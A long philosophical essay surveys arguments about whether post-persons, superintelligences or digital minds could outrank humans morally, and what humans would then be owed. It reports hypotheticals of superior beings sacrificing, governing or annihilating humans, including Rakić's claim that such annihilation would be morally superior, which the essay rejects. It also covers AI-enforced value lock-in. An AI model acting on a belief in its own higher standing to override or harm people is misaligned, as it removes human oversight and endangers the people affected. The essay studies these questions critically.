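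Agar argues by induction from three ranks of moral standing. Rocks have none, animals that can feel have some, and persons have more. He thinks practical reasoning, like mathematics, can improve without limit. Since the small range of minds people know about already includes more than one rank, he finds it unlikely that the endless range above it contains no others. He compares this to the search for intelligent life on other planets, which has only one known example, whereas he has three.

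Neiders points out that each step up in this series depends on a new kind of property. Animals outrank rocks because they can feel, and persons outrank animals because they can reason with one another, not because they feel more. If the series continues, the next rank should also depend on something new rather than on better reasoning. Three cases are also too few to show that a fourth rank exists. Drivers go from no licence to a learner's licence to a full one, but that doesn't mean there must be a fourth stage.

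Agar would let more capable minds settle the question. He says it still seems absurd to him that 0.999..., with the nines repeating forever, equals 1, but he believes it because mathematicians understand it better than he does. Neiders replies that a student can in principle learn to follow a teacher's proof, but humans could never follow the reasoning of post-persons (beings with higher moral standing than persons) and might not even recognize which beings were post-persons. There is also a conflict of interest, because a being that claims to outrank humans may gain a great deal from the claim, while mathematicians gain nothing if 0.999... equals 1.

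### Rawls's circle and Carter's opacity

Threshold accounts need to explain why differences in capacity stop mattering above the threshold. John Rawls offered a comparison with geometry in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Points inside a circle lie at different distances from the centre, but all are equally inside it. Rawls called being inside the circle a *range property*. For him, the range property that makes people equal is the capacity to have a conception of a good life and a sense of justice. A judge may have a more refined sense of justice than a bus driver, but both have one.

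The circle shows that people can be equal in one respect while differing in the capacities that make them so, but it doesn't explain why anyone should care about being inside it instead of the distance from the centre. The political philosopher Ian Carter tries to answer this with what he calls *opacity respect*. He argues that respecting people means treating them as opaque, which involves not looking inside them to measure how well they reason. For example, election officials check a voter's age and citizenship but don't grade her understanding of economics. Many people would find such a test insulting even if the grades were accurate. In *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021), Carter adds that people can have good reasons to consider only the range property without denying the differences beneath it.

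If every person is owed opacity respect, more capable minds would owe it to humans, and ought not to rank them by how well they reason, even if they could measure it exactly. But adults judge the reasoning of small children and make decisions for them without insulting them, and more capable minds might see humans the same way. To answer this objection, Carter would have to show that an ordinary adult's ability to run her own life is enough to earn her opacity respect, no matter how much better others could run it.

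### Is the line drawn where it suits humans?

Wherever philosophers put the threshold for moral standing, some being will fall just short of it, and it seems arbitrary to give that being much lower standing than one that is only slightly more capable. The usual reply is that the threshold is merely vague, like the boundary between a hill and a mountain. A vague threshold leaves some cases unclear, but there may still be a good reason to put it roughly where it is. A threshold is arbitrary if there is no good enough reason to put it at one level rather than another, and *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that thresholds for moral standing are arbitrary in this sense.

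The paper's solution is to have the threshold mark only a modest rise in standing. Any large difference in standing between two beings on opposite sides of the threshold must then come mainly from how far apart they are. But if distance matters that much, it should also matter between one person and another. The paper concludes that nobody can consistently hold both that persons are equals and that they rank far above animals, and it rejects the second claim. By the same reasoning, more capable minds couldn't consistently treat one another as equals and also claim to rank far above humans.

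Critics also suspect humans of having drawn the line in their own favour. McMahan finds it "too congenial to be true" that humans and post-persons would all be equals while every animal ranks below them. Douglas, whom Neiders quotes, says it would be "surprising good fortune" if the threshold for the highest standing lay just below the ability of an ordinary adult.

Some of this apparent good fortune can be explained without luck or bias. A species has to be able to give and ask for reasons before it can argue about moral standing. If abilities evolve gradually, the first species to have that argument will probably be only a little above Buchanan's threshold, as humans are. Bostrom argues similarly that the first species to build a technological civilization will probably be barely intelligent enough to do it. But this explanation doesn't show that there are no higher thresholds.

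### Kagan's hierarchy

Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, accepts that humans may not have the highest moral standing. He defends a hierarchy of standing in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), which he summarizes in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*. He reasons that the features that give beings moral standing come in degrees, and that beings with more of them should count for more unless there is a special reason they shouldn't. A person therefore counts for more than a dog, and a dog for more than a fly. Kagan says this doesn't excuse the way people treat animals now, which he calls a moral horror.

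Kagan argues against what he calls *unitarianism*, the view that the same harm matters equally whoever suffers it. One of his objections concerns fairness. Many people think help should go first to whoever is worst off, and a mouse's life contains much less of value than even a very deprived person's life. If mice and people had equal standing, people would therefore have to put improving the lives of mice ahead of helping one another, which Kagan finds absurd. In a review essay on Kagan's book, Huub Brouwer and Willem van der Deijl reject two central premises in his argument for a hierarchy of moral standing.

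Kagan admits that his view allows for "superior beings" who would rank above humans, which he finds humbling but not unacceptable. However, his argument about fairness shows how humans might lose out. Next to superior beings with wonderful lives, humans would be the worst off. Unitarians who put the worst off first would have to help the humans, but on Kagan's view the superior beings could reply that humans count for less, roughly as he says mice count for less than humans.

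A hierarchy would also rank some humans above others, which is uncomfortable. Kagan accepts that humans with the most severe cognitive impairments would have lower standing than other humans, but he gives them some credit because they could have been persons, so they would still rank above animals with similar minds. Ordinary adults would also differ slightly in standing, but he thinks these differences are small enough to ignore, given how far any adult ranks above a fly.

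For readers who want full equality among ordinary adults, Kagan suggests that moral standing might rise in steps, with all ordinary adults on the same step. His book defends steps on practical grounds: people need moral rules they can follow, and they can't reliably measure small differences between one another's minds. That is a good reason for people to use a few broad steps, but a mind that could easily measure those differences might not need the steps.

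### Three routes to superhuman standing

Schwitzgebel describes three ways a being could have higher moral standing than a human. Each depends on a different assumption about what gives humans their standing.

A being might have higher moral standing than a human if it had much more of something that already counts, such as pleasure, rationality or the ability to flourish in friendship and creative work. But people don't apply this idea to one another. Someone with intense joys and sorrows doesn't deserve more consideration than a calmer person, and a brilliant colleague doesn't deserve more than a dull one. Schwitzgebel therefore thinks the difference would have to be so large that it became a difference in kind. Otherwise, the new being could have the same formal standing as a human but still get more weight in practice because it had more to gain or lose. An extreme case is the "utility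 monster", an imaginary being that gets far more happiness than anyone else out of everything it receives.

A being might also have higher moral standing than humans because it has some important property, which Schwitzgebel calls *Z*, that humans lack and can't even conceive of. A sea turtle can feel pain but could never understand cryptocurrency, and there may be things equally far beyond humans. Someone who thinks only pleasure and pain matter can dismiss *Z* unless it gives a being more of either. But many people think several properties give a being moral standing. They would need a reason to believe that humans have all of them, and Schwitzgebel doesn't see one.

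This route fits the pattern Neiders found in Agar's three ranks, where each higher rank came with a new kind of property. But nobody can recognize a property they can't conceive of, so if an AI said it had *Z*, humans couldn't tell whether that was true. The possibility of *Z* gives humans a reason to doubt that they have the highest moral standing, but it doesn't help them identify which beings have higher standing.

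The last route to higher standing doesn't require the being to have any superior quality. "One person, one vote" works because people are easy to count, but AI minds might divide, overlap, merge and leave backups. Schwitzgebel imagines a being that can split into a hundred copies whenever it likes and merge them later. If it splits the night before an election, it isn't clear whether it should have one vote, a hundred or some number in between.

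How we should count the copies may depend on what is at stake. If all hundred are in pain, there seem to be a hundred pains, and stopping them matters more than stopping one. But if someone deletes ninety-nine of the copies an hour after the split, the survivor still has nearly everything the others had, so the deletion seems much less serious than killing ninety-nine people.

Many separate beings can together outweigh one human even if none of them has higher moral standing. A city matters more than a single villager, but no citizen has higher standing than he does. Schwitzgebel's argument therefore supports higher standing only for a being that can't be divided into separate people. His clearest case is a huge mind whose parts do as much thinking as several humans, but overlap so much that nobody can say where one subject ends and the next begins. People might have to give this single being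 more weight than they give a human.

### Dignity and relationships

Some traditions don't base human standing on capacities. A reader who commented on Schwitzgebel's essay objects to ranking at all, drawing on the Jewish and Christian tradition that God created humans in his own image. The reader argues that human dignity is a gift everyone receives equally, and "One cannot grade what is given." This view protects a baby or a severely disabled adult as fully as it protects a professor. It also means that a machine couldn't outrank people just by thinking better.

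But this tradition has sometimes ranked beings. Thomas Aquinas, the most influential medieval theologian, thought that humans bear God's image because they have intellects. He concluded that angels bear it more perfectly because their intellects are better, so on his account the image comes in degrees. A believer who wants to deny that any being could have higher standing than humans therefore needs the version in which the image is purely a gift, and must also hold that God hasn't given more of it to anyone else.

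Other views base standing on relationships. The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, argues that every human being is "some mother's child" and that this relationship matters morally whatever the child can do. A well-known saying in the southern African tradition of ubuntu is that a person is a person through other persons. These views explain why a family would be outraged if a hospital ranked their daughter alongside a chimpanzee.

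Relational views don't give a being higher standing for being more intelligent. But if standing rose with the number of relationships, a chatbot that talks to hundreds of millions of people might outrank nearly everyone. Defenders of these views can avoid this by saying that belonging to a community or being someone's child is enough for full standing, and that further relationships add nothing. But then they too are using a threshold, and they have to explain why a lonely person who has outlived all his friends meets it and a popular chatbot doesn't.

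### Does intelligence itself count?

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks a being matters more simply because it is better at learning and solving problems. When intelligence seems to count, it is usually because it affects something else that counts.

If moral standing depends on sentience (the ability to feel), intelligence matters only through its effect on experience. A toothache hurts a struggling student as much as a gifted one. Greater intelligence can make suffering worse, since someone who understands a diagnosis may dread the months ahead. But it can also make suffering easier to bear. A child at the dentist knows the pain will end soon, whereas a dog at the vet doesn't. A more intelligent mind might feel more than a human, less, or nothing at all.

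If standing depends on moral agency, intelligence matters more, because giving reasons requires thinking. But being good at other kinds of thinking isn't enough. A brilliant mathematician doesn't have higher standing than her less gifted brother, and she doesn't lose any when her powers decline with age. The beings in DeGrazia's example have a claim to higher standing mainly because they are much more reliable morally, not because they know more languages.

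An AI could conceivably have moral standing without feeling anything. Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that a being can have moral standing either because its life can go well or badly for it or because it is autonomous. He thinks a being could be autonomous without having such a life, though he notes that on some plausible views autonomy requires consciousness. If he is right, an AI that governed itself might matter morally even if nothing was good or bad for it.

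Even then, intelligence alone wouldn't be enough for higher moral standing. A mind might prove theorems that no human could follow, yet feel nothing and have no aims of its own. It might predict which reasons will persuade people, yet never treat a reason as a ground for changing what it does. Such a mind would have no standing on an account based on sentience, and on Buchanan's account it would rank below any ordinary teenager who can see that she ought to apologize for a lie.

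## What would humans be owed by more capable minds?

Humans could lose out to more capable minds even if nobody broke any moral rules. Their moral standing might fall below that of the new minds, or it might stay equal while the new minds had more to gain. The difference matters for how humans could be treated. Suppose a hospital has one donor liver, which would give one patient thirty more years and another patient two. The hospital could fairly give it to the first patient. The second patient goes without the liver but is still an equal, so nobody may take his kidneys to save someone else. If his standing had fallen to a monkey's, surgeons might think they could take them.

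### Agar's "supreme opportunities"

Agar worries about a fall in human moral standing. He argues that people shouldn't create post-persons, beings with higher moral standing than persons, even if post-persons would always treat humans as humans deserve.

Part of his worry concerns emergencies, such as a reactor that will destroy a town unless a few workers die. He agrees with McMahan that humans would be more likely than post-persons to be sacrificed. But such emergencies are rare, and he allows that humans might accept the extra risk in return for the scientific progress post-persons would bring.

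He is more troubled by "supreme opportunities", in which a sacrifice would bring a large benefit rather than prevent a disaster. People don't let researchers kill a patient in an experiment, however many others would gain, but they allow lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys. Chances to benefit come up far more often than emergencies, so a being that others may sacrifice for benefits is in much greater danger than one they may sacrifice only in emergencies. Post-persons who had developed from humans might find humans ideal for medical research, just as human researchers find monkeys useful because they are related to us.

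Whether post-persons would be entitled to do this depends on what protects humans now. A woman might be safe from such experiments because she can reason about what to do, in which case she would still be safe after post-persons arrived. Or she might be safe because nobody involved has higher standing than she does. She would then lose her protection as soon as post-persons stood to benefit, which Agar calls "moral demotion". He prefers the second explanation because it fits how we treat other living things. It is permissible to feed carrots to rabbits and to experiment on monkeys to help humans, so it seems that higher beings may sacrifice lower ones.

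Agar doesn't expect humans to get much in return. Monkeys have helped researchers study Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would treat a monkey with Parkinson's before a human patient. By analogy, post-persons would help humans only after meeting their own needs. Humans couldn't complain about this treatment if they deserved no better, but they could complain about the people who had created post-persons. Similarly, people who starve in a hotter world could blame earlier generations for their emissions, even if everyone shared the remaining food fairly. Agar concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating post-persons, since nobody has a duty to create them.

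The pattern Agar relies on doesn't favour demotion, however. Carrots and monkeys can't reason about whether to take part in an experiment, so they would lack protection on the other explanation too. Agar needs an example in which it is right to sacrifice, for a benefit, someone who can understand the plan and refuse, and he doesn't have one. Demotion would also make a person's right not to be cut open depend on who else exists. Hauskeller (2013), in *The moral status of post-persons*, describes talk of moral standing as mostly shorthand for differences in capacities, and the arrival of post-persons wouldn't change that person's capacities.

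Thomas Douglas suggested to Agar that if post-persons ranked only slightly above humans in moral standing, the difference might matter only in emergencies. Agar expects a large gap because the known ranks are far apart, but their spacing is weak evidence about a hypothetical rank.

### Do humans have a complaint?

In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), Douglas finds a mistake in Agar's comparison with monkeys. He points out that Agar's post-persons always treat humans justly, whereas people often mistreat animals. Agar should therefore compare humans under post-persons with animals in a world where people always treated them as they should. People in that world would perhaps owe monkeys good medical care in return for any experiments, and it isn't clear that the monkeys would be worse off than if people had never existed.

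Douglas also argues that the harm to humans might be justified even if they weren't compensated for it. He imagines a godlike observer looking at a world with all the present animals but no people. Adding people would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives. He doubts that adding them would be wrong, and he thinks the value of post-persons' lives might outweigh the harm to humans in the same way. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) similarly objects that Agar's argument favours ordinary persons. In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013), Douglas adds that although humans might have less protection, the overall distribution of protection needn't get worse.

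These are good reasons to think that a world with post-persons could be better overall, but the humans made worse off by it would still have a complaint. A couple who wanted an exceptionally gifted child wouldn't be justified in exposing their neighbours to medical experiments to have one, however wonderful the child's life would be. If they gave up the plan, there would be no child to complain. Douglas has a stronger case when existing humans become post-persons themselves, because they would gain protection, but humans who refused the change would still be made worse off.

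The philosopher David Wasserman doubts Agar's proposal that humans should defer to post-persons about their rank. He also doubts that post-persons would claim a higher rank. Agar borrows from Michael Smith the view that moral truths are what fully rational and informed people would agree on. Wasserman considers Agar's faith in moral expertise extreme, even for someone who believes in moral truths, because Smith pointed only to the slow growth of agreement on issues such as slavery, women's rights and democracy.

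Educated men were once sure that their superior reason entitled them to decide for women and workers, but most of their successors gave up that claim. If wiser minds continued in the same direction, they would be less likely than humans to rank themselves above others.

### Rakić and Crutchfield on morally better beings

In *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, Rakić (2015) reaches the opposite conclusion to Agar. He pictures post-persons as beings who always do what they believe is right. Most people know they should leave the last seat on a bus to a pregnant woman, but a tired man may take it anyway. Rakić thinks closing this gap between belief and action would be enough to raise a being's moral standing.

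He expects post-persons to spare humans, because even ordinary people hesitate to wipe out chimpanzees and because post-persons would owe their existence to humans. But he says that if they did decide to annihilate humans, their decision would be "by necessity" morally superior to humans' wish to survive. He therefore thinks people have a duty to create them, although he allows that it might be practical to wait or to proceed gradually.

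A fanatic also does what he believes is right, and one who never loses his nerve is more dangerous than one who sometimes does. Rakić therefore needs beings with better moral beliefs as well as stronger wills. He can add this to his definition, but then nobody could be sure that a real being met it, and a decision to kill eight billion innocent people would be strong evidence that it didn't. There is also no obvious duty to create such beings. Rakić derives one from people's duty to improve their own moral judgement, but creating a being with better judgement does not in itself improve the judgement of the people who created it.

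Crutchfield, in *Engendering Moral Post-persons*, argues that creating morally superior post-persons would be in humans' own interest. Such post-persons would probably resemble the best humans. One of Crutchfield's examples is Leopold Socha, a Polish sewer inspector and former thief who helped Jews hide in the sewers of Lvov in 1943 and brought them food and prayer books. People like Socha put the interests of others before their own, so moral post-persons should do the same for humans.

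How post-persons would treat humans depends on whether they would count us as "others". Socha risked his life for people, but we can't infer from that how he treated pigs. A post-person could be selfless toward other post-persons and still think it acceptable to use humans.

It's also hard to recognize a moral hero. Crutchfield's other main example is Jean Vanier, who founded the L'Arche communities for people with intellectual disabilities. People had admired him for half a century when, in 2020, an inquiry commissioned by L'Arche found that he had drawn at least six women into manipulative sexual relationships. It would be even harder to judge the character of an entirely new kind of mind.

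### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

Humans could keep equal standing and still end up with very little. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism, the view that people should produce the greatest total well-being, by imagining a utility monster that gains more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. Utilitarians would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to it. Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine one life millions of times as good as the best human life, but he pointed out that an enormous population could have the same effect.

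In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that people may one day be able to build "super-beneficiaries", beings that are far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. They distinguish these from "super-patients", which would have higher moral standing than humans. They concentrate on super-beneficiaries, which could have very strong claims even if their moral standing were only equal to that of humans.

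They describe nine ways in which digital minds might get more out of resources, including these:

- **Lower costs.** If the energy that supports one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would buy 120 times as much life.
- **Speed.** A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would have a thousand years of experience in one year.
- **Stronger pleasures.** A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having young, but no single meal matters as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, and engineers wouldn't have to copy this.
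- **Easy preferences.** If well-being consists in getting what one wants, engineers could make a mind that wants only for there to be at least fourteen stars.

The example of the stars may reveal more about the theory of well-being than about digital minds. Some philosophers count only reasonable desires toward well-being and could deny that such a mind was doing well. But the other routes to a super-beneficiary don't rely on that theory, and only one of them would need to work.

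Digital minds could also multiply quickly. If a million of them doubled every month, there would be a trillion after twenty months. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this argument confuses one mind outweighing a human with a crowd doing so. That is a fair criticism of how Shulman and Bostrom use "super-beneficiary", and it matters because limits on copying would help against a crowd but not against a single mind with enormous pleasures.

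### Dividing a fixed supply

Suppose humans and digital minds share 1,000 units of energy. Each unit produces 1 unit of well-being if humans use it and 10 if digital minds do. Humans need 100 units of energy to live decently.

| Rule | Energy for humans | Energy for digital minds | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 500 | 500 | 5,500 |
| Highest total | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Highest total, with a minimum for humans | 100 | 900 | 9,100 |

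The rule that maximizes total well-being gives humans nothing, even though it counts their well-being equally. The minimum keeps them alive and lowers total well-being to 9% below its maximum.

In reality, the first units would be worth more to humans than later ones, because food and heat matter more than a second car. If each of the first 40 units were worth 20 to humans, maximizing the total would give them those 40 units, but only until digital minds could get more than 20 out of a unit. Digital minds might not have the same diminishing returns, since they could use extra energy to run another copy.

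People who reject utilitarianism face a version of the same problem. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income, paid by governments after AI has taken most jobs. Suppose taxes could support ten billion people, which is more than enough for everyone alive. If a trillion digital minds had an equal right to the money, each share would be about 1% of what a human needs, so humans would starve on an income that a digital mind might live on comfortably.

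### Shulman and Bostrom's proposals

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Someone who cares only about total well-being would get about 99.99% of what they wanted. Humans might also get 90% or more of what they wanted, because digital minds could make the economy vastly larger.

This works well in a large economy. If the supply in the example grew to a million units, 0.01% would be the 100 units that humans need, and setting them aside would reduce the highest possible total by only 0.009%. But in the original economy, 0.01% would be a tenth of a unit, so an early guarantee would have to be for a fixed amount instead of a percentage.

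Shulman and Bostrom also propose limits on copying. They ask what people would do if anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would probably require parents to set aside money for each child, or issue a limited number of permits. If people could copy themselves, the law might make all the copies share one vote. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such rules would be fair for humans, similar rules could be fair for digital minds.

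The hardest part would be making the agreement last, because digital minds would soon outnumber humans and those created later would not have been party to it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to protect the human share. They admit that it may be wrong to engineer someone's wishes to get their consent, but programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no neutral option. The request would also be modest, like parents teaching their children to respect other people's property, which is not generally seen as enslaving them.

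### What does the treatment of animals predict or justify?

Agar uses the treatment of animals as evidence of what higher beings would be entitled to do. Sparrow (2012), in *The Perils of Post-Persons*, uses it mainly to predict what they would actually do. He expects them to treat humans worse than any difference in standing could justify, because that is how humans treat animals. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food and exploit apes that have as good a claim to be persons as some humans do. Sparrow suspects that mistreating animals is part of how people mark themselves off as superior.

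How more powerful beings would actually treat humans depends on what those beings want. People keep hens in cages because they want eggs, but a machine probably wouldn't need anything from human bodies. Humans might be more like orangutans, which lose their forests to palm oil plantations even though the owners have nothing against them. There is some hope because people can still influence what AI wants, whereas orangutans had no influence over the plantation owners.

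The comparison is much weaker as a justification. If it is wrong to keep hens in cages, the practice can't entitle anyone to do the same to humans. If it is right, something about hens must make it right, and that may not be true of humans. For example, hens probably don't make plans for next year, as humans do.

If people defend eating pigs only on the ground that humans are more intelligent, a superintelligence could use the same argument against them. But they wouldn't lose their own rights by making a bad argument, just as a thief doesn't lose the right not to be robbed.

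### Do civil liberties assume equal ability?

More capable minds might also restrict humans' freedom for their own good. Overcoming Bias' *Future Incompetence* quotes the philosopher Daniel Wikler on this possibility. He notes that people with mild intellectual disabilities may manage well on a farm but not in a city, because the majority has arranged city life to suit itself. If they move to the city, they become incompetent, and society takes away some of their rights to protect them. Similarly, if most people enhanced their minds, they would arrange society to suit themselves, and everyone else might be unable to cope. Wikler concludes that the enhanced would be entitled to take away the others' rights if their intentions were humane.

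For example, enhanced people might write 90,000-page mortgage contracts that they could read in a minute. An ordinary woman could lose her house by signing one, so enhanced people might appoint a guardian to manage her money.

*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* replies that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberty of incompetent people, but doesn't let enhanced people restrict the liberty of ordinary ones. This argument treats competence as a threshold that ordinary adults have already passed. Wikler's farm example challenges that assumption, since it suggests the threshold rises when society becomes more complicated.

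English law suggests a better answer. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, people lack capacity for a particular decision only if they can't understand, remember and weigh the relevant information or communicate a choice, even after getting all practicable help. An unwise choice doesn't by itself show that they lack capacity. The woman might fail this test for the mortgage, but she could still decide whom to marry, even if enhanced people would choose better. Before appointing a guardian, they would have to explain the contract to her in terms she could follow. They could easily write her a summary, since they can read 90,000 pages in a minute.

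They would also share responsibility for her difficulty. If a town council replaced every ramp with stairs, it couldn't then justify excluding wheelchair users from meetings by saying they were unable to get in.

*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* raises the possibility that "superenhanced" beings might claim a right to create political institutions too complicated for ordinary humans, just as adults run institutions that children and some disabled adults can't take part in. But most children can take part once they grow up, whereas ordinary humans might be shut out permanently. Societies also don't have to make political rights depend on ability. British law, for instance, doesn't take the vote away from adults who lack mental capacity.

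### Legal persons

The law already recognizes persons with very different abilities. A baby is a legal person and so is a company, but a chimpanzee isn't. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, explains that legal systems recognize some persons, such as companies, because doing so is useful, and others, such as humans, because they deserve recognition for their own sake. He thinks states could make AI systems legal persons too, but shouldn't for now.

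His strongest reason is that companies could use AI persons to avoid blame. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell injured people to sue the car, which owns nothing. He also says that machines only simulate suffering. He is more certain of this than the science of consciousness allows, but his point about blame holds whether or not machines suffer.

Making AI a legal person wouldn't in itself lower humans' standing, just as recognizing companies didn't. But Chesterman suggests that the question may one day become whether AI will recognize humans. One of his examples is a 2014 case in which a New York court refused to treat a chimpanzee called Tommy as a legal person, reasoning that rights come with duties that chimpanzees can't carry out. Critics replied that babies can't carry them out either. If AIs ran the courts and gave legal persons duties too complicated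 for humans, the New York court's reasoning would exclude humans as well.

In New Zealand, the Whanganui River is a legal person, and human guardians protect it by speaking for it. Humans, unlike the river, have opinions of their own. If AI guardians spoke for humans, people could be safe and well fed without having any say in how they lived.

Chesterman takes some comfort that, historically, the circle of legal persons "rarely shrinks", but it can shrink for people who have lost power. Nazi Germany stripped its Jewish population of citizenship in 1935 and later took away nearly all their other rights.

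### Would a superintelligence feel it owed humans anything?

In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) asks how a superintelligence with feelings might judge humans. He proposes eight principles it could follow and rates his confidence in each as "high" or "low". He admits that these ratings are subjective and that no empirical evidence supports the principles, so they rest entirely on the arguments for them.

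He has high confidence in what he calls "recurprocity", the idea that a superintelligence might treat humans well in the hope that its own successor would treat it well. But the superintelligence would need a reason to think its successor would follow its example, and it might do better to design a kind successor. People who expect superintelligence already have the same motive to treat animals well, but this hasn't ended the caging of hens.

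Van Belle also suggests that a superintelligence might preserve humans as insurance, because they may have kinds of experience that machines can't reproduce. This would be a reason to keep some humans, as botanists keep seeds, but not to keep all of them or leave them free. Another of his principles is to give beings the benefit of the doubt about whether they can suffer, as Britain did in 2022 when it legally recognized lobsters as sentient, though the law didn't itself stop cooks from boiling them alive.

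He is equally confident that a superintelligence would put its own needs first. He doesn't say which principle would take priority when the two conflict, so together they could be consistent with almost any treatment of humans.

Van Belle doubts that artificial minds would feel they owed humans anything for creating them. If he is right, Rakić can't count on gratitude to protect humans. How grateful such minds ought to be depends partly on why humans made them. Children whose parents had them only to send them out to work don't have much to thank their parents for, and AI companies make models to sell the work those models do.

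## Should present human values bind the minds that come later?

If humans can't count on gratitude from more capable minds, they could try to decide in advance what those minds will want and keep it from changing. *Value lock-in* is a state in which one set of values controls the future and is very hard or impossible to change. The philosopher William MacAskill popularized the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes his comparison of present society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon cool and set.

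### How values could become permanent

For years the idea of lock-in had little technical support. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* admitted that its case for lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and lacked an in-depth report. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman then wrote one, "AGI and Lock-in" (2022). They argue that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

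Values change partly because people die. A king can raise his son to share his beliefs, but the son may grow up to disagree. A digital mind doesn't have to die, and its owners can copy it exactly, including its goals.

Stored data decays, but computers can repair it. Suppose a computer keeps eleven copies of a file, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year. Once a year the computer compares the copies and resets each bit to the value most of them have. A mistake survives only if at least six copies have the same bit wrong in the same year. A full description of a human brain takes about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, and even for a record that large, the chance that any mistake survives in a trillion years is about two in a million. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far enough apart that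 no single fire or saboteur could reach most of them.

Even with a perfect record of the founders' goals, the institution would have to work out how to apply them to situations the founders never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could start up stored minds that share the founders' values and ask them. It could also compare a long-running mind with a fresh copy, and reset the long-running one if the two disagreed.

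The institution would also have to survive its rivals. If most of the world's economic and military powers set it up together and let it defend itself, no outsider could overthrow it. Loyal AIs could replace human soldiers and officials, whose desertion has brought down past regimes.

Copying and error correction are technical steps that computers already perform. Building an AI that has the goals its founders intended is an unsolved technical problem. Choosing those goals and gaining enough power to enforce them everywhere are political steps.

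Robin Hanson doubts that the political steps will happen. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), he points out that firms, cities and software can outlive any person, yet they change a great deal. He also notes that long life doesn't bring power, since it is easy to imagine a world full of competing immortals. His examples support the first point less well, because firms change as their staff leave and their customers want new things, and they have had no way to restore a founder from a backup. But he is right that lasting values control the future only if whoever holds them wins. He thinks MacAskill's account of how they would win relies on an unlikely scenario in which one AI improves itself so fast that it takes over the world.

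MacAskill has since described other routes. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, space settlement, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings, and people's ability to modify themselves. He isn't very confident that these will happen. His longer essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, introduces "lock-in escape velocity", the idea that a group that can hold power for twenty years may by then have the technology to hold it for two hundred. This resembles Kurzweil's hope that life expectancy will one day rise by more than a year each year.

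Values could also become fixed without anyone planning it. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that people will leave more and more decisions to AI systems, and that a few AI companies now choose how those systems use their discretion.

### Confucianism and the end of slavery

A video script by A Happier World retells MacAskill's best-known historical case, which comes from China. During centuries of war between rival states, Confucianism was one of many competing philosophies, now known as the Hundred Schools of Thought. The Qin dynasty, which unified China in 221 BC, favoured a harsher doctrine called Legalism and burned other schools' books, but it fell after fifteen years. The Han dynasty then made Confucianism official, and candidates for government posts kept studying the Confucian classics until 1905.

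His other main case is the abolition of slavery. He argues that it wasn't inevitable, because slavery was still profitable when Britain abolished it, and the campaign against it owed a great deal to a small number of Quakers. If he is right, slavery could have survived into a world with cars and computers.

These cases don't establish a general law that values start out flexible and become rigid, a claim that Crooked Timber calls contentious. Confucianism also changed a good deal over two thousand years and eventually lost its official place. China's rulers had to teach it to each new generation, which could reinterpret it. The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe wouldn't have this problem, so the Chinese case may understate how long AI could keep a doctrine in force.

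### What if present values are mistaken?

People who make present values permanent may make their mistakes permanent too. But if they leave values free to change, later minds may come to want something no human would endorse.

Slavery shows how serious a permanent mistake could be. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature, and John C. Calhoun told the US Senate in 1837 that slavery was "a positive good". In March 1861, Congress even tried to protect slavery from later generations by approving a constitutional amendment that would have forbidden any future amendment allowing Congress to abolish it in the states. War broke out before enough states had ratified the amendment, and in 1865 the states ratified one that abolished slavery instead. The politicians of 1861 could only write their rule down, but if an incorruptible police force of AIs had enforced it, the four million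 people then enslaved and their descendants might never have become free.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) argues that hardly anyone, whatever their politics, should believe that values have since become good enough to keep. Opponents of abortion see more than 70 million wrongful killings a year. Environmentalists see the destruction of whole ecosystems, socialists see extreme inequality, and many religious people think most of the world follows the wrong faith. Forethought itself suggests that the suffering of farm animals may cancel out most or all of the gains in human well-being over the last few centuries. All of these groups have a reason not to freeze the values of 2026, even though they disagree about what is wrong.

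Fixed values can also protect people. West Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would give up the principle of human dignity, because its drafters had just seen a modern country abandon that principle within a few years. Leaving all values open to change means accepting that a later majority might bring slavery back.

### Hanson on ordinary change

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (Overcoming Bias, around April 2023), Hanson argues that people would dislike their descendants' values even without AI. He assumes that human cultures can take almost any form, that they have changed at roughly the speed of technology and the economy, and that technology and the economy will probably change more than fifty times faster within a century or so. At fifty times the present pace, cultures would change as much in twenty years as they now would in a thousand. A woman who retired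 at 65 might by 85 have as little in common with her neighbours as a medieval nun would have with a modern Londoner.

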